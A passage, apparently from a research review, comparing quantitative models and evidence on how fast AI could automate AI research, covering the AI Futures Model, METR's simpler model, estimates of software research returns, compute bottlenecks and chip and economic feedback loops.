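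The model also now includes retraining time, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland now thinks taste improves faster, which speeds up takeoff. He raised its slope from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and the advantage of the best researchers over the median from 3.7 to 4.

Together these raise m by about 16%. If β stayed the same, each doubling of research speed in his median case would take only about 6% longer than the last, instead of 20%. With the same β, Kokotajlo's slope of 3 would make each doubling about 11% shorter than the last. The two forecasters use the same equations, but their estimates of how fast taste improves fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

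One of the three forecasters now gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, adjusted down from the model's 70% and nearly 90%. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project update quotes Kokotajlo's medians from the forecast website as November 2028 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and December 2028 for full automation of AI research. The order is odd, since the first kind of AI should also be able to do AI research. The project warns that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. All these forecasts now assume that nobody slows AI development.

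### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, found it hard to understand and far too sensitive to how the time horizon grows. Changing that one assumption could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model, from February 2026, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its main equation is a version of the research law:

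dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much research gains from more labour and more computing power. As in the Full Takeoff Model, people move to the tasks that AI can't yet do, so L is divided by 1 − f.

To be conservative, Kwa assumes that tasks can't replace one another at all, which means an elasticity of substitution (σ) of zero. The remaining human tasks then limit output however much AI does on its own tasks, so automating a share f of tasks multiplies effective labour by exactly 1/(1 − f). In the Full Takeoff Model, this is the minimum gain. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution between coding tasks.

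A second equation determines how much AI can automate:

f/(1 − f) = (C · S/E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises from there. In the middle of Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow 17-fold to raise f, the share of tasks AI can do, from 50% to 73%, and by 5.7 orders of magnitude to raise it from 50% to 99%. In this model, the share never reaches 100%, however capable AI becomes.

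Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, in most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its 2026 level and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient as in 2026.

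Most of this doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year. If it continued at that rate, AI would reach 99% automation in late 2031, with middle values for the other inputs. The full model gives a slightly later date because harder-to-find ideas and slowing growth in computing power more than offset the extra research effort. Automation adds little because labour has an exponent of only about 0.2, so multiplying labour by 100 makes research less than three times as fast.

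The result is most sensitive to β and v. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date is only 2034. From this and other variations, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This conclusion goes beyond his equations, in which people always do some of the research.

The model doesn't predict how long takeoff lasts after AI has automated research. It has no separate variable for research taste, so it can't represent AI that chooses experiments far better than any person. It also rules out accelerating growth in software unless chips or staff grow at an accelerating rate, so its smooth curves aren't evidence against an intelligence explosion. Like the AI Futures Model, it leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy.

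### How much AI already speeds up research

Both models take as inputs how much AI helps today and how quickly that help is growing. In Kwa's model, the speed-up of research labour is 1/(1 − f), so the speed-up minus 1 is f/(1 − f), which grows roughly exponentially under his second equation. AI Futures Project's simple method extrapolates the same kind of quantity for coding. This quantity doubles about every nine months with Kwa's middle values, whereas Kokotajlo assumes five months. Measuring how fast the speed-up is growing could therefore settle much of the disagreement about dates.

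Experiments measuring how much AI speeds up developers have become difficult to run. In late 2025, METR randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and found that AI made the work between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. But developers chose which tasks to submit. One told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case they had to do them without AI. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Developers who expected AI to help a lot were also less likely to take part.

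Surveys give higher numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers, about the AI tools they used between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The value figure is the better input for a takeoff model, because people also use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. It implies an f between 29% and 50%, close to Kwa's assumption. According to ClawdBytes (2026), the value figure was 1.3 a year earlier, which would mean that the value multiplier minus 1 doubles every 7 to 29 months. METR recommends that future surveys question managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff.

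Anthropic's surveys suggest much faster growth. In September 2025, the median answer among 30 heavy users of its coding tool was a speed-up factor of 1.25. By April 2026, the geometric mean was 4. If these figures are taken literally, the speed-up factor minus 1 doubled every two months. Kokotajlo lengthens this to 3.5 months because the April model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. The two surveys also reported different kinds of average, and employees may overestimate how much their company's product helps them. Greenblatt's private estimate of the speed-up for all AI research labour is only 1.7.

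Code output provides a check that doesn't rely on asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues, in an analysis for METR (2026), that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. His formula is

U = [s · g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

where U is the researcher's overall speed-up, s is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ is how easily code can replace other research work. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, eight times the code implies a U of about 2. If they spent half, it implies about 2.8. The value of σ hardly changes these results anywhere between 0.5 and 2. The calculation does assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which is doubtful when code has become so cheap to produce.

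The development of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, provides similar evidence. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each contributor's daily output would have taken an engineer without AI. The share of days in a high-output group rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch calls this evidence suggestive rather than causal, because nobody did the same work without AI.

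The estimates lead to very different dates. The fourth column of the table below uses Kokotajlo's simple method. The last column uses Kwa's middle values and assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year.

| Evidence | Speed-up | Implied f | Years to automated coder | Years to 99% research automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR experiment, low end | 1.04 | 4% | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| METR experiment, high end | 1.2 | 17% | 2.7 | 6.9 |
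| Greenblatt's estimate | 1.7 | 41% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic's merged code, if a third of time went to coding | 2 | 50% | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Anthropic staff survey | 4 | 75% | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Each row uses its figure as the speed-up of both coding and research labour, though the sources measure different things. A fourfold gain in coding alone would speed up research labour by less and imply a lower f. Anthropic puts the share of work that AI does with at most broad human oversight at 26% by August 2026. Using that share as f would imply a speed-up of only 1.35, which is probably too low because AI also contributes to work that people supervise closely.

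These measurements are better evidence of when AI will automate research than of how long takeoff will last afterwards. In the AI Futures Model the two are connected, because faster automation of coding tends to go with faster improvement in taste. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in AI 2027's median case, about twice the share across all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is real, since a later takeoff would start with far more computing power.

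The first direct tests of taste disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which persuaded Lifland to raise his estimates, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research questions that have checkable answers. The *TASTE* result suggests a lower starting level of taste in the AI Futures Model, and the P-Zero result suggests a higher one. To estimate m, researchers would need to give the same test to a series of models and see how quickly their scores move through the human range.

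## Diminishing returns and experiment limits in software research

Davidson and Houlden start their software explosion with r, the returns to software research, at 1.2. Lifland's settings in the AI Futures Model imply about 0.8. On a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up at 1.2 and slows down at 0.8. The outcome also depends on whether plentiful AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. The evidence on both r and this substitution comes from years when humans did the research and computing power grew quickly.

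### Estimating returns from past progress

In the research law, software efficiency S grows at the rate a · R^λ · S^(−β). If this rate has been steady for years, growth in research effort R must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This gives a simple formula:

r = λ/β = growth rate of S ÷ growth rate of R

If efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or 1.33. If we ignore the parallel penalty, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.33) = 1.68 times as much research as the last. Once AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up as long as this factor is below 2.

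A steady trend determines only the ratio of λ to β, so halving both would fit the same history. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, distrust the separate exponents for this reason and hope that the ratio is more reliable. The value of β also depends on the measure of software. Davidson and Houlden measure software in copies of AI, which they assume double twice as often as training efficiency, and this alone halves β. Their β of 0.25 therefore isn't directly comparable with the 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use.

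Research effort is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill count published papers, but a count of papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision. Counting staff and computing power at AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. Data on efficiency are also poor. Most fields have only an average growth rate, though chess programs have ratings that show their progress over time.

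### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Training runs stop getting larger | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
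| Software moves closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments nearly triple r, and the other three divide it by more than three. The final figure is close to the starting one only because these large, uncertain changes nearly cancel out. The starting estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4.

The factor of 2 for capability converts smarter AI into an equivalent number of extra copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson's surveys of AI researchers suggest a smaller benefit, equivalent to a factor of about 1.1, which would make r about 0.7. However, counting copies undervalues smarter AI if some discoveries need a genius.

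The increase for later improvements is about the same as Davidson and Houlden's allowance for them in their software doubling time. In particular areas, individual techniques of this kind have often helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. But Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might diminish steeply if the underlying model doesn't improve.

Davidson and Houlden cut r by a quarter to account for limited experiment compute, which looks too small for their model, where research depends equally on labour and compute. If both inputs had grown at the same rate, holding compute fixed would halve r, from 4 to 2. Compute has probably grown faster than staff, which would make the right cut even larger. They chose a smaller cut because they think the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply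 of chips, so researchers haven't been able to do many more such experiments. If this is wrong and the cut should be half, r ends up at about 0.8.

To account for the fixed size of training runs, Davidson and Houlden compare two studies of image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of ability and found a doubling time of 16 months. Researchers may find easy improvements each time larger training runs become possible, and OpenAI's method leaves out some of those gains. However, the studies also cover different periods and use different methods, so scale may not explain the whole difference.

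The last adjustment assumes that software is ten orders of magnitude from its limits and will advance three of them by 2030. Elsewhere, Davidson and Houlden give a median distance of eleven orders of magnitude after full automation, which implies about fourteen today. Using that distance gives a final r of 1.3, so the inconsistency matters little.

They also estimate r from lower running costs alone, so that they don't have to convert gains in intelligence into an equivalent number of copies. This gives a range of 1 to 2, and they conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in capability. But this estimate omits all three downward adjustments, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much research improves as AI gets smarter.

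### Other estimates

Davidson and Daniel Eth's 2025 Forethought paper compares image recognition with four other areas. Epoch's central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get a very rough r of 4 by comparing a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

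Allowing for greater capability and improvements after training, they arrive at a range of 1 to 4. They lower it to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, so their evidence doesn't establish that r would exceed 1 in a software-only explosion. (Returns in chip research have historically been higher, at about 5 to 7.)

The chess estimate deserves extra weight because its data are better. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) put r at 0.83 for chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so r could be above 1 but is more likely to be below it. However, chess programs don't do the research that improves them, and their development may have little in common with that of language models.

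Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r from paper counts are higher, including 1.89 for language models. Their second method uses growth in staff and computing power at OpenAI. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute 3.7-fold and training efficiency 3-fold. They assume compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, close to its share of spending. These figures give an r of just under 1 when both staff and compute grow. If compute is fixed, only labour can grow, and it accounts for one third of research effort. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which lowers even the language-model estimate to 0.63.

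Cunningham and colleagues also count staff and compute together. They estimate that research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. They then test whether AI already helps research enough for progress to sustain an acceleration. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient is worth about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. To sustain an acceleration, those points would have to raise research effort 2.7-fold, or by roughly 15% per point. Reports from AI engineers suggest about 9% per point, which raises effort only about 1.8-fold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI probably hasn't reached the threshold, although the figure has been rising.

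Future estimates will also have to count AI's own labour. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Leaving out this labour would make research look more productive than it is and overstate r.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of computation on tasks it can already perform, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, a growing AI workforce has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads the same workforce over more tasks. A lasting acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 for both.

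For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly staff growth (about 2.4-fold) and gets returns of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has recently doubled every 131 days. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Removing the part due to growing compute gives returns of 3.45. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Efficiency is usually the weaker of the two, and uncertainty about its growth rate affects the result more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli doesn't treat 49% as a probability, and the model leaves out experiment compute.

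| Estimate | What it measures | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | All software, compute fixed | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | All software, compute fixed | None given | 0.5–2 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition, compute growing | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, compute growing | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
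| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

### A thousand times the labour

Suppose AI labour rises a thousandfold while experiment compute stays fixed. Suppose also that research initially depends equally on both, and that λ, the exponent for the parallel penalty, is 0.6. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, research effort rises by the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6 times. With the parallel penalty, software progress becomes 31.6^0.6, or about eight, times as fast.

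At σ = 0.5, research effort is

(½ · 1/1,000 + ½ · 1)^−1 = 1.998

times its original level, and progress becomes only 1.5 times as fast.

| σ | Research effort | Pace of software progress | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 times | 7.9 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The middle row uses a value of σ that Davidson examines in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He calculates that, at this value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. The limit in the table is lower because it includes the parallel penalty.

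A σ slightly below 1 can end an acceleration early. With Davidson and Houlden's medians, r is 1.2 when labour and compute matter equally. As the supply of labour grows, extra labour becomes less useful and r falls. It reaches 1 after software has improved 5.4-fold at σ = 0.83, or just 1.4-fold at σ = 0.5. If labour and compute mattered equally before full automation, the 900-fold jump in labour would already have reduced r to 0.5 at σ = 0.83, so progress would slow down from then on.

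Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. By this calculation, they could be right even if σ is fairly close to 1. But the result is also sensitive to β. If labour and compute matter equally at the start and β is 0.15 instead of 0.25, r starts at 2. At σ = 0.83, the acceleration then lasts until software has improved about 240-fold. In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch argued that the duration depends crucially on how much research needs both experiments and insight, and said it knew of no good estimate.

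### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. If σ equals 1, the part of λ that comes from labour must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this fairly implausible because even a fixed team of people would then make faster and faster progress.

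To estimate σ, they look at how companies respond to prices. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computation, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible should increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, and analysed them in two ways:

| Input alongside labour | Estimated σ | Standard error |
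|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest training runs | −0.10 | 0.18 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

The results differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest training runs become ten times as big, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Companies bought much more compute per researcher as its price fell, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But when Whitfill and Wu count full-sized experiments instead, they find that companies seem to keep running them despite the rising cost, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

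The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This also fixes the number of full-sized experiments, so their second analysis, which controls for training compute, can estimate how companies respond to prices only from the number of staff. The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The staff figures also include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate some of the wages.

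### Getting more from the same chips

Better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes ten times as efficient, a company can train ten times as many models of a given ability on the same chips. AI labour and experiments then both increase as software improves. Research effort rises in proportion to S, whatever the value of σ, and progress speeds up if λ exceeds β. With Davidson and Houlden's median exponents, r would be 2.4.

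This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. Eth and Davidson imagine that every researcher could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, but researchers may learn little from such experiments about a much more advanced system. In their second analysis, Whitfill and Wu assume that experiments have to scale with the largest models. More efficient algorithms then reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability but also make the largest models more advanced, so the number of useful experiments a company can run doesn't increase.

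Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. A one-off gain of this kind makes research faster but doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments as the largest models advanced. Predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is also easier than discovering which new design will work best at that size. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) finds that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test.

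AI could also choose experiments more carefully. Eth and Davidson expect plentiful AI labour to find bugs before an experiment starts, stop the experiment once the important results are in, and compare the findings with everything already known. The gains from removing bugs end once experiments have none left. Better research taste could keep increasing the value of each experiment for longer, which is why it matters so much in the AI Futures Model.

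Finally, research could move to areas that need less compute, such as better prompts or software that helps a model use tools. Eth and Davidson even consider a return to AI that researchers design explicitly rather than train. But easy areas may run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code that uses chips at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. Similarly, if two processes each use half of the compute, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. AI that improves only some parts of the system could therefore produce a short burst of progress that ends when the other parts become the bottleneck.

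Eth and Davidson accept that these workarounds may slow research considerably. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on experiment compute mixed because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

### Software gains that depended on more compute

The benefits of software improvements such as the transformer grow with computing power, even if researchers discover nothing new. An estimate of r that counts this gain as a result of new research will be too high for a world with fixed compute.

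The growth rates below come from surveys of the evidence by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues. The last column compares each rate with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, about 2.4-fold a year, and does not correct for fixed compute.

| Measure of software efficiency | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| All AI software, highest estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| All AI software, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
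| Running AI at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

The last two rows come from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. By this method, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

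An r of 0.1 is probably too low even for fixed compute. A company would keep the gains it already had, and its researchers could look for new designs that work well on its existing chips. But it would no longer gain automatically from using the same designs in ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues put software progress at 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs and 1.5-fold for small ones. If fixed compute slowed progress from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16 would fall to about 0.44, and their final r to about 0.9.

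Other evidence suggests that plenty of progress is possible without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But the researchers who made these improvements could borrow ideas that companies had discovered with far more compute, which a company with no access to larger training runs couldn't do.

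### Experiments that would help

The most direct test of σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then measure how much each team improves the same software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to reduce the cost. They also propose surveying managers, which would be cheaper, about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

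Doubling the labour would reveal little about σ, though. If labour and compute matter equally and λ is 0.6, the results would be:

| Increase in labour | Pace of progress if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.23 times | 1.19 times |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 1.5 |

A manager or a small experiment could hardly distinguish 1.23 from 1.19. A hundredfold increase would give a much clearer answer, and companies can now try one by running more AI agents. A weak result might still mean that the agents lack skill or get in one another's way, so researchers would also need to vary the compute.

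Ho and Whitfill suggest a way to test whether small experiments are enough. Researchers could choose the most promising algorithms from small training runs, before seeing any large-scale results, and then check how well those algorithms work in large runs. If their choices kept succeeding as the size gap between the runs grew, experiment compute would be less of a bottleneck. But only a few companies have enough compute to run this test at the largest scale.

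Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that measure the effects of better algorithms and better training data separately. These would show how much a software explosion depends on AI producing its own data.

AI companies could improve the estimates of r without new experiments by publishing how quickly their best models become cheaper to train and run, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs when efficiency growth is in the slowest fifth of its range, but occurs 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth.

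## Feedback through chip design, chip production and economic output

Software research doesn't have to pass the threshold by itself if AI also designs better chips, builds more of them and earns the money to pay for them. In NBER Working Paper 35155, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate how strong these loops must be together. Their condition adds up the extra AI labour that each loop produces when the economy starts with slightly more AI labour.

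### One technology, then two

Suppose AI does all software research, and the returns to that research (r) are 0.6. One percent more AI labour then eventually makes software 0.6% more efficient. The same chips can run 0.6% more AI, which leads to a further gain of 0.36%, then 0.22%, and so on. In total, the original 1% grows to 1%/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5%. If r were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last, and the total would have no limit.

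Now suppose AI also does all chip research, again with returns of 0.6. One percent more AI labour then improves both software and computation per dollar by 0.6%. The AI workforce depends on the product of the two, so it grows by a further 1.2%. Neither technology could keep accelerating alone, but each speeds up research on the other, and their combined effect exceeds the 1% needed to sustain acceleration.

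If AI does only half of the tasks in a research field, 1% more AI labour adds about 0.5% to research effort, which halves the return from that field.

### Output that pays for chips

Suppose AI does a tenth of the tasks in ordinary production. Then 1% more AI labour eventually raises output by 0.1%. If spending on chips is a constant share of output, chip purchases also rise by 0.1%. AI can also raise output indirectly, by helping with research on technologies other than AI, such as engines, medicines and crops.

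Growth becomes explosive if the four loops together return more AI labour than they started with:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one sector: production (fY), software research (fS), chip research (fH) and research in the rest of the economy (fA). Each β is the rate of diminishing returns in one of the three kinds of research. The formula assumes no parallel penalty, so 1/β is the sector's r. α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − α is labour's share. Dividing by labour's share makes the last term larger. This accounts for the additional machines that the economy builds when technology improves, which raise output again.

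Production has no β because making more of the same product doesn't get harder the way discovery does. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can make twice as much. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the condition in terms of money. Each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

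### How much automation it takes

The paper's values are about 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH and 3.1 for βA. With 60% of income going to labour, the loops have these strengths:

| Sector | Return if AI did every task in it |
|---|---|
| Production | 1 |
| Software research | 1 |
| Chip research | 5 |
| Other research | 0.54 |
| All four | 7.54 |

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, that share has to exceed 1/7.54, or 13%. The threshold is also 13% if labour receives two thirds of income. If AI works only in software and chip research, it has to do 1/6 of the tasks, or 17%. If it works only in chip research, it has to do 1/5, or 20%.

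Chip research provides two thirds of the total. Automating a task there contributes five times as much as automating a task in production, and about nine times as much as automating one in other research. (The summary gives ten times as much as in production, which doesn't match the paper's values.) Fully automating other research would return only 0.54, so it couldn't cause an explosion by itself. A review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek similarly concludes that machines that can build more machines would greatly raise growth, whereas automating research alone may not be enough.

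Full automation of software research alone gives r = 1, the boundary case in which software on a fixed stock of chips grows at a steady exponential rate. That rate doubles if computing power doubles.

Automating 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors adds 0.05 × 6.54, or 0.33, for a total of 1.33. Such a small share matters because software improves so quickly. If AI does 5% of chip research, software has to become a million times as efficient to double the effort that goes into chips. Software that triples in efficiency each year would reach that level in less than 13 years, even if its rate of improvement never rose. Better chips then make software improve faster, which brings the next doubling sooner.

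The paper's simulation takes six years to reach infinity, while Chan and colleagues' software-only model takes about 19 months. The simulation takes longer because its progress accelerates only as chips improve or become more numerous, whereas software progress in Chan and colleagues' model accelerates even with fixed chips.

The thresholds depend less on the disputed value of software returns than one might expect. If r for software were 0.5 instead of 1, fully automating software research would return 0.5, and AI would have to do about 8% of the tasks in the other sectors to make up the rest.

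Growth also speeds up before the economy reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere doubles the long-run growth rate of output. At that level, each gain in AI labour leads, through the feedback loops, to a further gain 0.6 times as large, so an initial gain grows 2.5-fold in total. At 12%, each further gain is 0.9 times as large and the initial gain grows more than tenfold, so the last few percentage points of automation before the threshold have large effects.

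### Passing the threshold is not a date

Davidson and colleagues calibrate the six-year simulation to recent trends in AI progress and leave out bottlenecks caused by the tasks humans still do. They describe it as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to reach infinity.

A simpler calculation shows how sensitive the timing is. It keeps only software and chip research, and holds the number of human researchers and the chip budget constant. In this calculation, AI does all software research, and software efficiency initially triples each year. Computation per dollar initially doubles every two years, and better designs immediately improve the whole stock of chips.

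| Assumptions | Combined return | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 5% of chip research, βS = 1, βH = 0.2 | 1.25 | 7 |
| AI does 10% of chip research | 1.50 | 5 |
| AI does 1% of chip research | 1.05 | 13 |
| βH = 0.5 | 1.10 | 9 |
| βS = 0.83, so r for software is 1.2 | 1.45 | 3 |
| βS = 1.2, so r for software is 0.83 | 1.08 | 38 |

Each row after the first changes one assumption. The first row gives a date close to the paper's, and including the economic loop would make it earlier. The last two rows use values of r close to Davidson and Houlden's median and to the estimate for computer chess. Both satisfy the condition, but one takes three years and the other nearly four decades.

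A higher combined return doesn't always mean a faster explosion either. The last row has a slightly higher total than the third, but its explosion takes about three times as long. With r at 0.83, software progress keeps slowing unless better chips make up for it, and chips improve much more slowly than software.

Growing budgets would shorten these times. According to the summary, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, far faster than the chips in this calculation improve. Delays in making new chips would lengthen the times, as would a markup for fast expansion like the one in GATE.

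### When automation has to outrun bottlenecks

The 13% threshold depends on an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between tasks. At that value, the f in the condition stays the same however large the AI workforce becomes. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour gradually loses its value because the tasks still done by humans become a bottleneck.

If people and AI each do half of a sector's tasks, the two workforces start out equal, and σ is 0.5, then 1% more AI labour initially raises the sector's output by 0.5%. After the AI workforce has grown a hundredfold, another 1% adds only 0.01%. This weakens the loops, and an economy that started above the threshold can fall below it. Davidson and colleagues call this weakening endogenous dampening.

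AI can prevent this by taking over more tasks. In the example, the ratio of automated to human tasks has to grow in proportion to the AI workforce raised to the power 1 − σ. The table shows what share of tasks AI must do for 1% more AI labour to keep adding 0.5%:

| AI workforce compared with the human one | σ = 0.9 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 times as large | 61% | 82% | 91% |
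| 10,000 times as large | 72% | 96% | 99% |

During an explosion, the AI workforce would grow faster and faster, so the share of tasks left to people would also have to shrink at an accelerating rate. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth remains possible if automation advances quickly enough.

METR's model gives a rough idea of whether automation might keep up. With Kwa's middle values, the ratio of automated to human research tasks grows in proportion to effective compute to the power 0.35. If the AI workforce grows in line with effective compute, automation keeps up as long as σ is at least 0.65. The Full Takeoff Model's value, two thirds, is just above this threshold, and a σ of 0.5 is below it. This estimate combines numbers from models built for different purposes, so it mainly shows that plausible values fall on both sides of the threshold.

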